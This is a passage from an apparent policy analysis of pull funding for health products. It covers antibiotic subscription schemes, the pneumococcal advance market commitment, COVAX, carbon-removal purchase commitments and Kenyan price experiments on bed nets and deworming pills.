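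Drug companies use a higher number. *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline by implementing new R&D pull incentives* (2025), from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, puts the payment at $4.2 billion per antibiotic. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Kevin Outterson, a law professor at Boston University, and is in 2019 dollars. IFPMA notes that researchers have since raised another of his estimates from $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion to account for inflation. The same adjustment would raise the $4.2 billion to about $4.9 billion, nearly twice the Harvard figure.

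The gap arises partly because Outterson adds some company overhead to the published costs of development, while Evans and colleagues think those costs already include most of it. Evans and colleagues also assume that the drug will earn up to $50 million a year from ordinary sales, which can reduce the reward, whereas Outterson's $4.2 billion is for a subscription that replaces sales income. They say their result is very close to Outterson's $3.1 billion estimate, but that estimate is for a company that buys a drug partway through human trials for $500 million. Their own model starts much earlier, with a compound that has just shown activity against bacteria, so the $4.2 billion is a fairer comparison.

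Both numbers estimate what investors would require, not what a new antibiotic is worth, which could easily be much more or much less. Evans and colleagues calculate that six new antibiotics in a decade would cost about $16 billion, and they compare this with the $29 billion a year that resistance may cost the health systems of 34 mostly rich countries. This comparison overstates the return on that spending, because six drugs would prevent only part of the $29 billion.

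The promise also has to be believable. A company that starts work now would collect its last payment more than 20 years later, and a future government might refuse to pay. Evans and colleagues give the example of a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which the US Congress funded and then cancelled. They want legal protection for the payments. They would also let several companies qualify, as the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines did, because few investors would risk so much money if the second company to finish got nothing.

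### Britain's subscriptions

The UK has gone furthest in turning these ideas into policy. Its health service pays a fixed yearly subscription for an antibiotic, so the company gains nothing from overselling the drug and still has an income if it goes unused. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Subscription model for antimicrobials could be expanded*, the first two contracts, in July 2022, went to Shionogi for cefiderocol and to Pfizer for ceftazidime-avibactam. Each was worth up to £10 million a year for three years and could be extended to ten.

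NHS England (2020) said it set the £10 million limit as a fair share of a worldwide reward. The UK accounts for about 2.4% of global antibiotic sales and 4.2% of the combined GDP of the G20 group of large economies, and England makes up 84% of the UK. If every G20 country paid in proportion to its GDP, £10 million a year from England would imply a total of about £2.8 billion over ten years. That is well above the Harvard estimate at recent exchange rates.

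Within the limit, officials set the fees mainly by estimating how much each drug was worth to patients and the health service. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments justify their cost, made these estimates and concluded that both drugs were valuable enough for a subscription. The estimates required a lot of modelling, so NICE and NHS England designed a simpler system for later contracts. A panel awards points in three categories: effectiveness and unmet need, pharmacological benefits, and benefits to the health system. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* explains that the scores place each drug in one of four value bands, and that some drugs will not qualify.

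The expanded scheme is behind schedule. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* reported in August 2024 that NHS England had set aside £100 million a year for contracts worth £5 million to £20 million each. NHS England's tender notice, *NHS Antimicrobial Resistance Subscription Model*, gave a start date of April 2026. In June 2026 NICE still had to complete its final evaluations, according to NHS England's *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme*. The government now expects the contracts to begin in 2027, according to Marshall (2026) in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*.

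Companies had developed both pilot drugs before the UK offered to subscribe to them, so the pilot could not have caused their invention. It showed that a health service can put a value on an antibiotic and pay for access. The Public Accounts Committee called the scheme "world-leading", but nobody will know for years whether it encourages companies to start new projects. Britain is also too small to change companies' plans on its own. At the top rate, ten years of payments come to £200 million, roughly the $260 million that IFPMA considers the UK's fair share of $4.2 billion. The rest would have to come from other countries, chiefly the United States at $2.1 billion and the EU at $1.4 billion.

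Smaller national schemes have mostly helped to keep existing drugs available. Sweden guaranteed companies about $400,000 a year for each drug in its 2020–2022 pilot and had to pay only about half of that. Japan has budgeted about $9 million a year, possibly for several drugs. Germany allowed higher prices for reserve antibiotics used outside hospitals, but IFPMA says this has made little difference because hospitals use most of them.

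### Bills in Congress and vouchers in Europe

The American proposal is a $6 billion fund, described in *The PASTEUR Act (S.4875)* (2026) from Senator Michael Bennet's office. It would offer developers between $75 million and $300 million a year for up to ten years, or until a generic competitor arrives. The fund could pay in full for two antibiotics at the highest rate or eight at the lowest. If other countries contributed the shares that IFPMA proposes, $6 billion would cover America's part of the reward for nearly three antibiotics.

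Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023. Contagion's *PASTEUR Act Reintroduced in Congress* (2026) reports that a group of representatives introduced it a fourth time in February 2026. The Senate version followed in June. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* notes that Congress has not yet passed it, and describes a separate bill that would help researchers recruit patients for antibiotic trials. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

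The EU has chosen to reward antibiotic developers with a transferable exclusivity voucher, which does not appear in any government's budget. The developer of an important new antibiotic gets an extra year of protection from generic competition, which it can use for another of its drugs or sell to another company. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to create the voucher. They barred its use on drugs with annual sales above €490 million, because delaying generic versions of the biggest sellers would be very expensive.

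Health services would pay for the voucher by buying a brand-name drug for another year instead of a generic. Suppose this costs them an extra €300 million and is worth the same amount to the drug's maker. If the next-highest bidder would gain only €200 million, the maker may get the voucher for slightly more than that. The antibiotic developer then receives about €200 million, and the buyer keeps the other €100 million, which does nothing for antibiotics. The price also depends on which drugs are near the end of their protection, not on how good the antibiotic is. The American vouchers for tropical diseases have the same weakness.

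IFPMA still considers a well-designed voucher the most powerful reward available at the EU level, since no single European budget could easily provide the money. But with the €490 million limit, an extra year is unlikely to be worth more than about a third of the $1.4 billion that IFPMA wants from the EU.

### Access, proof and value for money

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) wants governments to spend more on antibiotic research but opposes the PASTEUR Act. In *The PASTEUR Act is Not the Way for the US Government* (2024), MSF Access objects that the 2023 bill would have separated a company's income only partly from the amount it sold, and not at all from the price it charged. A company could have collected its subscription while selling the drug at high prices to American private insurers and to other countries. The subscription payments would have stopped only if those sales exceeded five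 times the yearly subscription. A company receiving $300 million a year would have reached that limit at $1.5 billion in sales, far more than any new antibiotic is likely to earn.

The 2026 bill partly addresses this objection. The government would now deduct a drug's net revenue from the subscription, so a company that earned another $10 million from sales would lose $10 million in payments. Until sales exceeded the subscription, the company would have little reason to encourage unnecessary use. But it would also have little reason to register and supply the drug in poor countries, where resistance kills the most people. According to its summary, the bill requires companies to supply the drug reliably and support stewardship, but the summary does not mention affordable prices abroad.

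MSF Access would prefer the government to run more late-stage research itself, hire nonprofit developers or buy the patents, so that the government could decide who makes the drug and at what price. MSF Access says that public or nonprofit development would cost far less, and DNDi's work on sleeping sickness gives this some support. MSF Access also disagrees with Evans and colleagues about the science, which it considers a serious obstacle that needs push funding as well.

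Darrow and Powers argue that doctors seldom use new antibiotics because companies have not shown that these drugs help patients more than older ones do, and they cite Achaogen's tiny sales as an example. Most new antibiotics win approval in non-inferiority trials, which test only whether a drug is not much worse than an existing one. An antibiotic can kill resistant bacteria in a dish without saving more patients. Darrow and Powers also note that for each patient who dies of an infection that resists all the best drugs, 17 die of infections that those drugs can treat. Money for faster diagnosis or better infection control might therefore save more lives than money for new antibiotics.

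Madden, Minssen and Kesselheim make a milder version of this criticism in a 2023 viewpoint on the website of GARDP, a nonprofit that develops antibiotics. They support public money for new drugs but want the PASTEUR Act to favour those that have beaten the alternatives in patients with resistant infections. Where this is impossible, they would at least require clinical evidence that the drug works against a high-priority bacterium or addresses an unmet need. They also worry that Britain's points system is untested and hard for others to replicate.

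Supporters of subscriptions can reply that such trials are often impractical. Doctors can't ethically give a patient a drug they know will fail, and Achaogen found only 39 suitable patients for its trial. Society also wants the new drug before resistant infections become common, when a trial is hardest to run. The 2026 bill tries to partly address the critics' objection with a scoring system that rewards major clinical and public health benefits.

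The reply justifies paying for some drugs without proof of superiority, but not paying $3 billion for every drug that kills bacteria in a dish. Graded payments, with the highest rates for drugs that clearly help patients or attack bacteria in a new way, would take account of both points. They would still depend on officials' judgement, and Darrow and Powers warn that companies will lobby to influence those decisions. They also warn that earlier American incentives for antibiotics cost more than expected and achieved less.

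### Antibiotics found with AI

AI has made it easier to find substances that kill bacteria. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a model on about 2,300 molecules and used it to pick out halicin, a compound once studied as a diabetes drug. Halicin killed several dangerous bacteria in the laboratory and cured infections in mice. In 2025 an MIT team used AI to design new molecules, including one that worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another that worked against MRSA, a common cause of resistant infections in hospitals.

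Cheaper discovery would hardly change the $2.6 billion estimate, because the Harvard model leaves out the cost of finding a promising compound. AI would have to improve the later stages too. Evans and colleagues reproduce estimates by Sharma and Towse that show roughly how much this could help. Laboratory and animal testing cost about €14 million for each candidate, and only 35% passed. The three phases of human trials cost another €151 million, and about 24% of the drugs that entered them passed all three. Including the cost of failures, a successful drug costs about €420 million, with about €160 million of that spent on laboratory and animal testing.

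If AI made those tests unnecessary, the trials would still cost about €260 million for each success. A new antibiotic with median sales earns about $160 million in ten years, so it would lose money. Average earnings are higher, about $460 million, because a few antibiotics sell much better than the rest. Some projects could therefore earn back the cost of their trials, but the company would also have to pay for manufacturing and marketing, and investors would want a return for their years of waiting.

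AI could help more by predicting which drugs will fail in people. Evans and colleagues find that the chance of passing each trial phase affects the required reward much more than the phase's cost does. Better predictions might let the $6 billion in the PASTEUR Act pay for more drugs. But a large increase in new candidates could also divide the same few patients among more companies, lowering each company's sales.

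None of this would have saved Achaogen, which had already discovered plazomicin, tested it and won approval by the time it ran out of money. Even if AI had found the drug for free, sales of less than $1 million could not have paid for the factory, the staff and the remaining studies. Unless hospitals or governments pay for antibiotics they hope not to use, AI will mostly produce more promising compounds that nobody can afford to sell.

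## Evaluations of advance market commitments

Few schemes for paying antibiotic makers have run long enough to judge, but donors have already tried pull funding on a large scale for a childhood vaccine. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. At the time it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Economists, consultants and campaigners still disagree about what the commitment achieved.

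### The hold-up problem

A firm that builds a vaccine factory to serve poor countries has few possible customers. Gavi, an alliance of governments, foundations and vaccine makers, pays for vaccines in about 70 of these countries, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, buys them. Suppose a factory costs $400 million and can make 200 million doses at a running cost of $2 each. The firm needs $4 a dose to break even. But once the firm has built the factory, the buyer can offer $2.50. The firm will accept, because it still earns 50 cents a dose above its running costs, but it will lose $300 million overall. A firm that expects this won't build the factory, even if the buyer would have been willing to pay $5 a dose.

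Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) argue in *Advance Market Commitments* that it leads firms to build too little capacity for poor countries and sometimes to develop no vaccine at all. All three helped design the pneumococcal programme, so they know it well but also have a stake in its reputation.

Michael Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments as a remedy in 2004. Before the firm builds anything, donors bind themselves to pay a subsidy that rewards its investment, so the buyer can't bargain the subsidy away later. The firm must also cap its price close to the cost of production, which keeps the vaccine affordable.

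Countries that want the vaccine also pay a small part of the price. This protects donors from paying for a product that meets their written standards but that nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineers have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

### Inventing a vaccine or building a factory

Kremer and Glennerster were thinking mainly of diseases such as malaria, for which researchers still had to invent a vaccine. Economists call such a vaccine a technologically distant target. A target is technologically close when a vaccine is already in late trials and the main task is to build enough factories.

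When the target is distant, scientists know more than donors about whether an idea is likely to work, so it makes sense for donors to pay only for success. For a close target, published trials show that the vaccine works, but only the firm knows what it costs to make, so donors may offer too little and get no vaccine, or offer too much and waste money.

The pneumococcal commitment targeted a technology that was already close. Since 2000, the American company Wyeth had sold a vaccine against seven strains, which was earning nearly $2 billion a year by 2006. That vaccine took nine years to reach any country that Gavi supports, and it did not cover several strains common in poor countries. By the time of the pledge, GSK was in late trials with a vaccine against ten strains, and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, was testing one against 13.

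The planners had also considered HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, rotavirus and human papillomavirus. They chose pneumococcus partly to get a quick test of whether a commitment could increase supply, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first of two evaluations of results that Gavi commissioned. Kremer and colleagues point out that politics also favours products that are nearly finished, because their makers lobby harder than companies with an early idea, and politicians prefer programmes that succeed while they are in office.

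### How the $1.5 billion worked

The programme began in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year for 73 countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped their price at $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the subsidy fund equalled the share of the 200 million doses it promised to supply.

In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each secured 15% of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this out as an extra $3.50 on each of the first doses sold, which brought their price to $7.00. The $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or a little over two years of full production. Each company had to supply the rest of its 300 million contracted doses at no more than $3.50 each. If countries ordered every dose, it would receive an average of $4.25 a dose.

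Linking the subsidy to promised capacity probably mattered a great deal. If the fund had paid an extra $3.50 on every dose until the money ran out, a single supplier could have built a small factory and collected the entire $1.5 billion slowly. Snyder, Begor and Berndt modelled this choice with round numbers in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*. In their model, a lone supplier built enough capacity for 200 million doses a year with the link, but only 55 million without it. The link made no difference when three companies competed, because each wanted to win subsidy money before its rivals did, but the designers could not count on having three companies.

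The companies still took a considerable risk. They had to supply up to 30 million doses a year if countries asked for them, but Gavi did not have to buy that many. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of GSK's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. In the model, a supplier that expected an even chance of full demand or no demand took part only when it had these small guarantees.

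The $1.5 billion was also the smaller part of the cost. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if companies supplied the full 200 million doses for ten years, Gavi would have to spend $6.3 billion from its ordinary budget to cover the capped price. By March 2015 the fund had paid out $851 million, and Gavi had added nearly $1.2 billion. The results attributed to the commitment therefore include the effects of a very large ordinary aid programme.

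### What the vaccine did

By the time Kremer and colleagues wrote, three pneumococcal vaccines had qualified for the programme, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced one. By 2018, nearly half of the children in these 73 countries were getting all their doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, it cost about $83 to avert each disability-adjusted life year (DALY).

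The estimate of 700,000 lives saved measures the effect of the vaccine, not the added effect of the commitment. GSK and Pfizer would have brought their vaccines to market anyway, and Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer a pneumococcal vaccine, so some of the 700,000 children would have lived without the $1.5 billion. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual" for the commitment, because nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have arrived, what they would have cost or how much grant money donors would have spent on them.

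### The comparison with rotavirus

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against severe diarrhoea in infants, to get some idea of the difference the commitment made. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over much the same period without an advance market commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the countries Gavi supports by coverage worldwide, starting from the year the vaccine first went on sale. A ratio of 1 means the poor countries have caught up. The pneumococcal vaccine reached that point almost five years faster.

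They then converted the gap into a number of children. Suppose that in one year the ratio is 0.8 for pneumococcus and 0.3 for rotavirus, 30% of the world's infants get the pneumococcal vaccine, and the eligible countries have 80 million infants. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 million, or 12 million, fewer infants would have received it that year. With the real figures for nine years, the total was 67 million children. Each child gets three doses, and each dose saves about 0.063 DALYs, so the faster pace saved more than 12 million DALYs.

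Whether the commitment caused all of this depends on how similar the two vaccines were. In some ways, the rotavirus vaccine should have been easier to roll out, because it is cheaper to make and most infants need two doses instead of three. Gavi subsidized both vaccines, and both had well-funded campaigns to make health ministries aware of the diseases they prevent.

Rotavirus vaccines had other disadvantages from the start. An earlier one had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, so WHO restricted the ages at which infants could receive the newer ones until 2009. The commitment's planners had also considered rotavirus but chose pneumococcus instead. If they did so because pneumococcal vaccines looked especially likely to succeed, those vaccines might have spread faster even without the commitment.

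The two vaccines also affected each other. Officials interviewed for the second evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), recalled that rotavirus vaccine was in short supply, so countries looking for a new vaccine to introduce turned to the pneumococcal one. The shortage therefore slowed one vaccine and sped up the other, so the gap between them is larger than the commitment's effect. Kremer and colleagues see the worse rotavirus shortages as a sign that the commitment led firms to expand capacity faster, but the shortages could equally have had unrelated causes.

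The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, asked three reviewers to assess the paper by Kremer and colleagues, and all three were broadly positive. One, Joel Tan, repeated the comparison with other vaccines and found that they had spread even more slowly than the rotavirus vaccine. He suspected that the estimate of DALYs was somewhat too high, because it relied on old figures for a disease that had been declining for two decades before the programme began. Another, Dan Tortorice, wanted estimates based on different counterfactuals. Kremer and colleagues agreed that readers should interpret the calculation cautiously.

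Tan's check rules out the possibility that Kremer and colleagues happened to pick an unusually slow vaccine, but it doesn't separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of spending more money. Snyder and colleagues raised this problem in 2011. Donors might have achieved the same results by giving Gavi another $1.5 billion to buy vaccines in the usual way, and a comparison with a vaccine that received less money can't show whether they would have.

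### How much of the gap would justify the cost

Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine does so much good for its price that the commitment was worthwhile if there was "even a small chance" that it sped up adoption. Their numbers allow a rough test, which assumes that the $1.5 billion was entirely an extra cost and adds $4.50 for each additional dose ($3.50 for the vaccine and about $1 for delivery).

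| Share of the rotavirus gap due to the commitment | DALYs saved | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.7 million | about $190 |
| Half | 6.3 million | about $310 |
| A quarter | 3.2 million | about $550 |
| A tenth | 1.3 million | about $1,260 |

By the WHO standard, a health programme is highly cost-effective if it saves a DALY for less than a country's yearly output per person, which averaged $1,638 in the eligible countries in 2009. The commitment meets that standard even if it caused only a tenth of the gap. But some health programmes save a DALY for $150 or less, and the commitment is slightly less cost-effective than those even if it caused the whole gap.

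The table may understate the commitment's value for money, because part of the subsidy probably replaced money that Gavi would otherwise have spent on higher prices, and because the benefits continued after 2018. If Tan is right about the DALYs, though, the table may overstate it. The commitment was probably a good use of aid money by ordinary standards, but the evidence can't show that it was among the best available.

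### Two evaluations for Gavi

The evaluators Gavi hired reached similar conclusions six years apart. For the 2015 study, Boston Consulting Group interviewed 57 people and compared the pneumococcal vaccine with those for rotavirus and Hib, another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the first six years, 53 countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine, while 19 introduced each of the other two. The new pneumococcal vaccines reached poor countries only a year after rich ones.

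The 2021 evaluators estimated that the vaccine had saved 752,000 lives in 11 years. They estimated that it would have saved 346,000 if it had spread as slowly as the Hib vaccine, and 288,000 at the pace of the rotavirus vaccine. Both differences exceed 400,000 lives and are the most impressive numbers in either evaluation, but the evaluators call the comparison very imperfect. The Hib vaccine reached its first poor countries before Gavi existed and had no dedicated campaign until 2005.

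The evidence that the commitment increased supply is fairly strong. Companies shipped 3 million doses to the eligible countries in 2010 and 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer together spent about $500 million on extra capacity. They had planned some of this before the programme began, but both told the 2015 evaluators that the contracts had influenced their decisions.

Even so, the companies could not make enough at first. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in an estimated 23 countries, and up to 26 million children were born without access to it. The shortages arose partly because the vaccine is very hard to make and partly because of how UNICEF awarded the contracts. UNICEF deliberately ordered fewer doses than it forecast would be needed, to keep some of the subsidy for a third manufacturer that might bring prices down. GSK and Pfizer then saw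 no reason to build factories for doses that nobody had contracted to buy.

Later the problem reversed, and the companies made doses that countries did not order on time. Gavi's forecasts were consistently too optimistic, and both companies told the 2021 evaluators that they had stopped relying on the forecasts. This is a serious weakness, because a commitment works by persuading companies that there will be demand.

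The evaluators found that most national officials had never heard of the commitment. Officials introduced the vaccine because the disease killed many children, because Gavi encouraged it and because doses were available. The commitment could still have helped by making doses available and cheap. Indonesia, for example, was paying nearly $20 a dose and had put off vaccinating the whole country. Shortly before the programme closed, the government changed its rules so that it could buy through UNICEF at $2.90 a dose, and then went ahead with nationwide vaccination. This case is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between vaccines, because one government acted to get a particular price before a deadline.

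Neither evaluation found that the commitment had sped up research. The first two vaccines arrived on the schedule their makers had expected before the pledge. Only Panacea Biotec, an Indian company, said the commitment had led it to give its vaccine higher priority, and by 2015 that vaccine had completed only the first phase of trials in children. GSK and Pfizer did develop four-dose vials, a useful improvement but a much smaller achievement than a new vaccine. The vials take up less refrigerator space in rural clinics and cost less to fill.

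Boston Consulting Group thought the slow progress of later companies showed the limits of pull funding for difficult products. But it acknowledged that the programme was never a true test of pull funding for early research. A company starting from scratch in 2009 had little prospect of finishing before GSK and Pfizer had claimed most of the money.

### Did the donors pay too much?

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors picked the wrong disease and then overpaid. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines* (2020) argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because it was expensive, not because nobody had done the research. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, and cut their price by only about 15% over a decade. The donors never required the companies to disclose their costs. MSF would have required this,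 and would also have made companies share their technology with manufacturers in developing countries.

Kremer and colleagues reply that a donor has to offer a price the company will accept, which can be much more than the vaccine costs to make. A company may fear, for example, that a very low price in Africa will lead richer countries to demand one too. Offering too little is also a worse mistake than offering too much, because children die if the company refuses. They compared the $3.50 price with an offer of $2. If the money saved could otherwise have averted DALYs at $1,638 each, $3.50 was the better offer as long as the lower one carried more than a 1.5% risk of refusal. If the savings could have averted DALYs at $150 each, that risk had to be more than 25%.

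This is a good argument for erring on the generous side, but it doesn't show that $3.50 was the right price. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have taken part for less, since both stayed in when prices later fell. They note that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more per dose, and the American government $137. The price cap gave eligible countries a very large discount, even if a tougher negotiator could have got a larger one.

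Both sides agree that competition came late. Gavi's English summary of the second evaluation calls the programme "relatively ineffective at driving price competition". The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, reached the market about five years later than the designers had assumed, with a vaccine that cost $2 a dose. The company received $75 million, or 5% of the fund. MSF quotes its executive director, who had predicted that his company would be left "a few crumbs" while big drug companies took most of the money.

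The commitment did little to bring about the $2 vaccine. Serum began investing in the vaccine before the programme started, with technical help and push funding (grants) from the Gates Foundation, and promised the foundation a price of about $2 if Serum sold enough doses. Kremer and colleagues think that holding back some of the subsidy may also have encouraged Serum. If so, this approach had a serious drawback, because the same decision had contributed to the early shortages.

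A lower price has not yet transformed the market either. Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026), from a network of vaccine experts, reports that only nine low- and middle-income countries use Serum's vaccine, though they include India. Pneumococcal vaccines accounted for $1.47 billion, or about 30%, of Gavi's vaccine budget for 2021–2025. Paying $2 a dose instead of $2.90 would have saved up to roughly $450 million of that. But countries choose their own vaccine and must weigh the saving against the cost of switching and the strains each vaccine covers. Countries outside Gavi's programme often still pay $12 to $15 a dose.

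### COVAX

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Gavi reused the pneumococcal programme's name and some of its ideas for COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines. 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment* describes COVAX's aim as giving poorer countries vaccines at the same time as richer ones. MSF objected that Gavi was using the pneumococcal programme to give COVAX credibility.

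The pneumococcal fund made one offer to any company whose vaccine qualified, whereas COVAX negotiated a separate deal with each manufacturer. Under COVAX, countries also did not choose their vaccine, because WHO allocated the scarce doses. Demand was hardly in doubt in 2021, so the promise of a market mattered much less than it had for pneumococcus. David Manheim, the third Unjournal reviewer, thought that the real obstacles with COVID-19 were testing, approval and manufacturing, and that advance market commitments are less useful for a new disease of this kind.

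COVAX delivered its first doses to Ghana in February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. The delay for the new pneumococcal vaccines had been far longer, at a year. But COVAX had aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had signed contracts earlier and were ahead of it in the queue, and India stopped exports of a vaccine it relied on heavily. When the scheme closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi estimates that these doses saved at least 2.7 million lives in the poorer countries and territories.

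Like the 700,000 lives, this is an estimate of the vaccines' effect. Without the scheme, some of those countries would have bought doses directly or received them as gifts, though probably later and in smaller numbers. According to 3ie, Gavi commissioned independent evaluators to record the successes and problems up to the end of 2021. Their baseline study was meant partly to help Gavi make adjustments, so it could not have shown how many deaths the scheme itself prevented over its full life.

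### Carbon removal and other distant targets

Frontier, which pays companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently, uses an advance market commitment in a way closer to the idea's original purpose. The payments firm Stripe founded it in 2022 with Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and McKinsey, and together they pledged to spend $925 million by 2030. Almost nobody would otherwise buy this service, because everyone benefits from a cooler climate whether or not they pay.

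In 2023, Frontier's members agreed to pay $53 million to Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground. Charm has to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030 and gets paid as it delivers, at an average of about $470 a tonne. Frontier looks for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne. By 2025, Frontier's suppliers had delivered only a small part of the tonnes under contract. The purchases have given young companies a customer, but it is too early to say whether they have made carbon removal cheaper.

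Frontier also departs from Kremer and Glennerster's proposed design, which was an open offer to anyone who meets a standard. Frontier's staff instead pick individual companies and pay some of the youngest in advance. They therefore have to judge which technologies will work, and Frontier's members lose money if a prepaid company fails. This may be sensible when nobody can yet say exactly what a good product would look like.

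The original proposal remains largely untested for vaccines. The two malaria vaccines that WHO has recommended since 2021 relied on grants and public research, without a large advance commitment to buy them. The closest equivalent under discussion is probably the American plan for antibiotic subscriptions, which Congress has not passed. Kremer and colleagues believe that a commitment for a distant target could do more good than the pneumococcal one did. They suggest that donors launch several commitments at once, so that a quick success with one product keeps politicians interested while scientists work on harder ones. Boston Consulting Group's findings suggest that the harder products would also need grants.

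## How existing products reach people: price experiments and adoption records

A product can work well and cost only a few dollars without reaching most of the people it could help. Price experiments provide good evidence about how existing products reach people. Historical adoption records cover many more products, but the causes of adoption are more open to dispute.

### Bed nets in Kenyan clinics

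Insecticide-treated bed nets keep mosquitoes off the people sleeping under them and kill some mosquitoes, so neighbours benefit too. In parts of Africa where malaria is the leading cause of death among young children, the nets cut child mortality by at least 20%. In the 2000s a net cost about $5 to $7, more than most families there could afford. Aid workers disagreed about whether to give nets away or charge a small fee. Supporters of fees argued that people who pay nothing may leave the net in its bag or use it for fishing.

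Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this argument at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. They randomly chose which clinics would give nets away and which would sell them, and at what price. Four clinics offered no nets, for comparison.

| Price of a net | Clinics | Women who took one |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 99% |
| $0.15 | 5 | 92% |
| $0.30 | 3 | 82% |
| $0.60 | 3 | About 40% |

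Even the highest price was below the $0.75 that clinics in the area normally charged. A few weeks later, researchers made unannounced visits to some of the women at home. About 62% said they were using the net, and the share did not rise clearly with the price. Based on uptake and use together, 65% of the women were protected when nets were free, compared with 15% when nets were $0.60.

Cohen and Dupas also tested whether paying for a net makes people value it more. They gave a surprise discount to some women who had already put down their money, and some of these women got the net free. Those who received the discount used their nets about as often as those who paid in full. The fee also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most, since buyers were no more likely to be anaemic, a common sign of malaria in pregnancy.

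In a model of child deaths, free nets saved more than twice as many lives as nets sold at $0.60, under every assumption tested. The cost per life saved was about the same, because charging a fee saves a little money on each net but protects far fewer people. The results on use are less precise than those on uptake, because so few women bought a net at the highest price. The experiment also couldn't show whether free nets put local shops out of business, which matters to anyone hoping a commercial market will eventually take over.

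### A school fee for deworming pills

Michael Kremer, who helped invent the advance market commitment, found an even sharper drop in an earlier experiment with Edward Miguel. Intestinal worms infected more than 90% of pupils in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. A Dutch charity had been giving out deworming pills in schools and wanted families to share the cost. In 2001 it introduced a fee at 25 randomly chosen schools and kept the pills free at 25 others. The average fee was about $0.30 per child, a fifth of what the treatment cost.

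*The Illusion of Sustainability* (Kremer and Miguel, 2007) reports that 75% of families took deworming pills where they were free and 19% where there was a fee. The size of the fee hardly mattered. At schools that charged, children with worms were no more likely than other children to get the pills, so the fee did not direct treatment to those who needed it.

The charity also tried cheaper ways to control worms. Lessons about worms did not lead more pupils to wear shoes, wash their hands or stay out of infected water. Staff asked some pupils in advance whether they would take the pills, hoping a promise would make them more likely to do so. Nearly all said yes, but this did not increase the share who took the pills.

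Fees did let the charity treat slightly more children with its own budget. With $1,000, it could treat about 677 children for free or 728 if their families paid $0.30 each. But those families would pay $218 in total, so each of the 51 extra children would cost $4.26, almost three times the cost of treating a child for free. J-PAL's *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products* (2018), a review from a network of economists who run randomized trials, overstates the cost of the fee by giving $4.26 as the cost of every child treated under it, not just the extra 51. Researchers have since disputed how much mass deworming improves health and schooling, but the finding about fees doesn't depend on that.

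### Why a few cents matter

One explanation is that poor families often have no cash on hand. In a Ugandan study that J-PAL describes, people with two weeks' notice of a sale would pay an average of $2.34 of their own money for a bed net. When researchers gave them enough cash to buy one, they would pay more than twice as much. In India, 52% of households bought at least one full-price net when they could borrow the money. Five years later, only 11% bought a subsidized net when they had to pay cash. The difference is large, although the five-year gap weakens the comparison.

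Families refused to pay even very small amounts for deworming pills, so lack of cash can't be the whole explanation for low take-up. Kremer and Miguel estimate that three-quarters of the benefit of treatment goes to other people, who become less likely to catch worms. The treated child's health improves gradually over months, while any stomach ache from the pills comes at once. Parents who knew more families at schools that had started treatment early were less likely to accept the pills and more likely to call them ineffective. Free samples help a company sell a product only if experience of it attracts buyers, and here experience put people off.

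The evidence is mixed on whether a price of zero especially increases uptake. Any fee drove most families away from deworming, but raising the price of bed nets from zero to $0.15 reduced uptake by only seven percentage points, and most of the drop came between $0.30 and $0.60.

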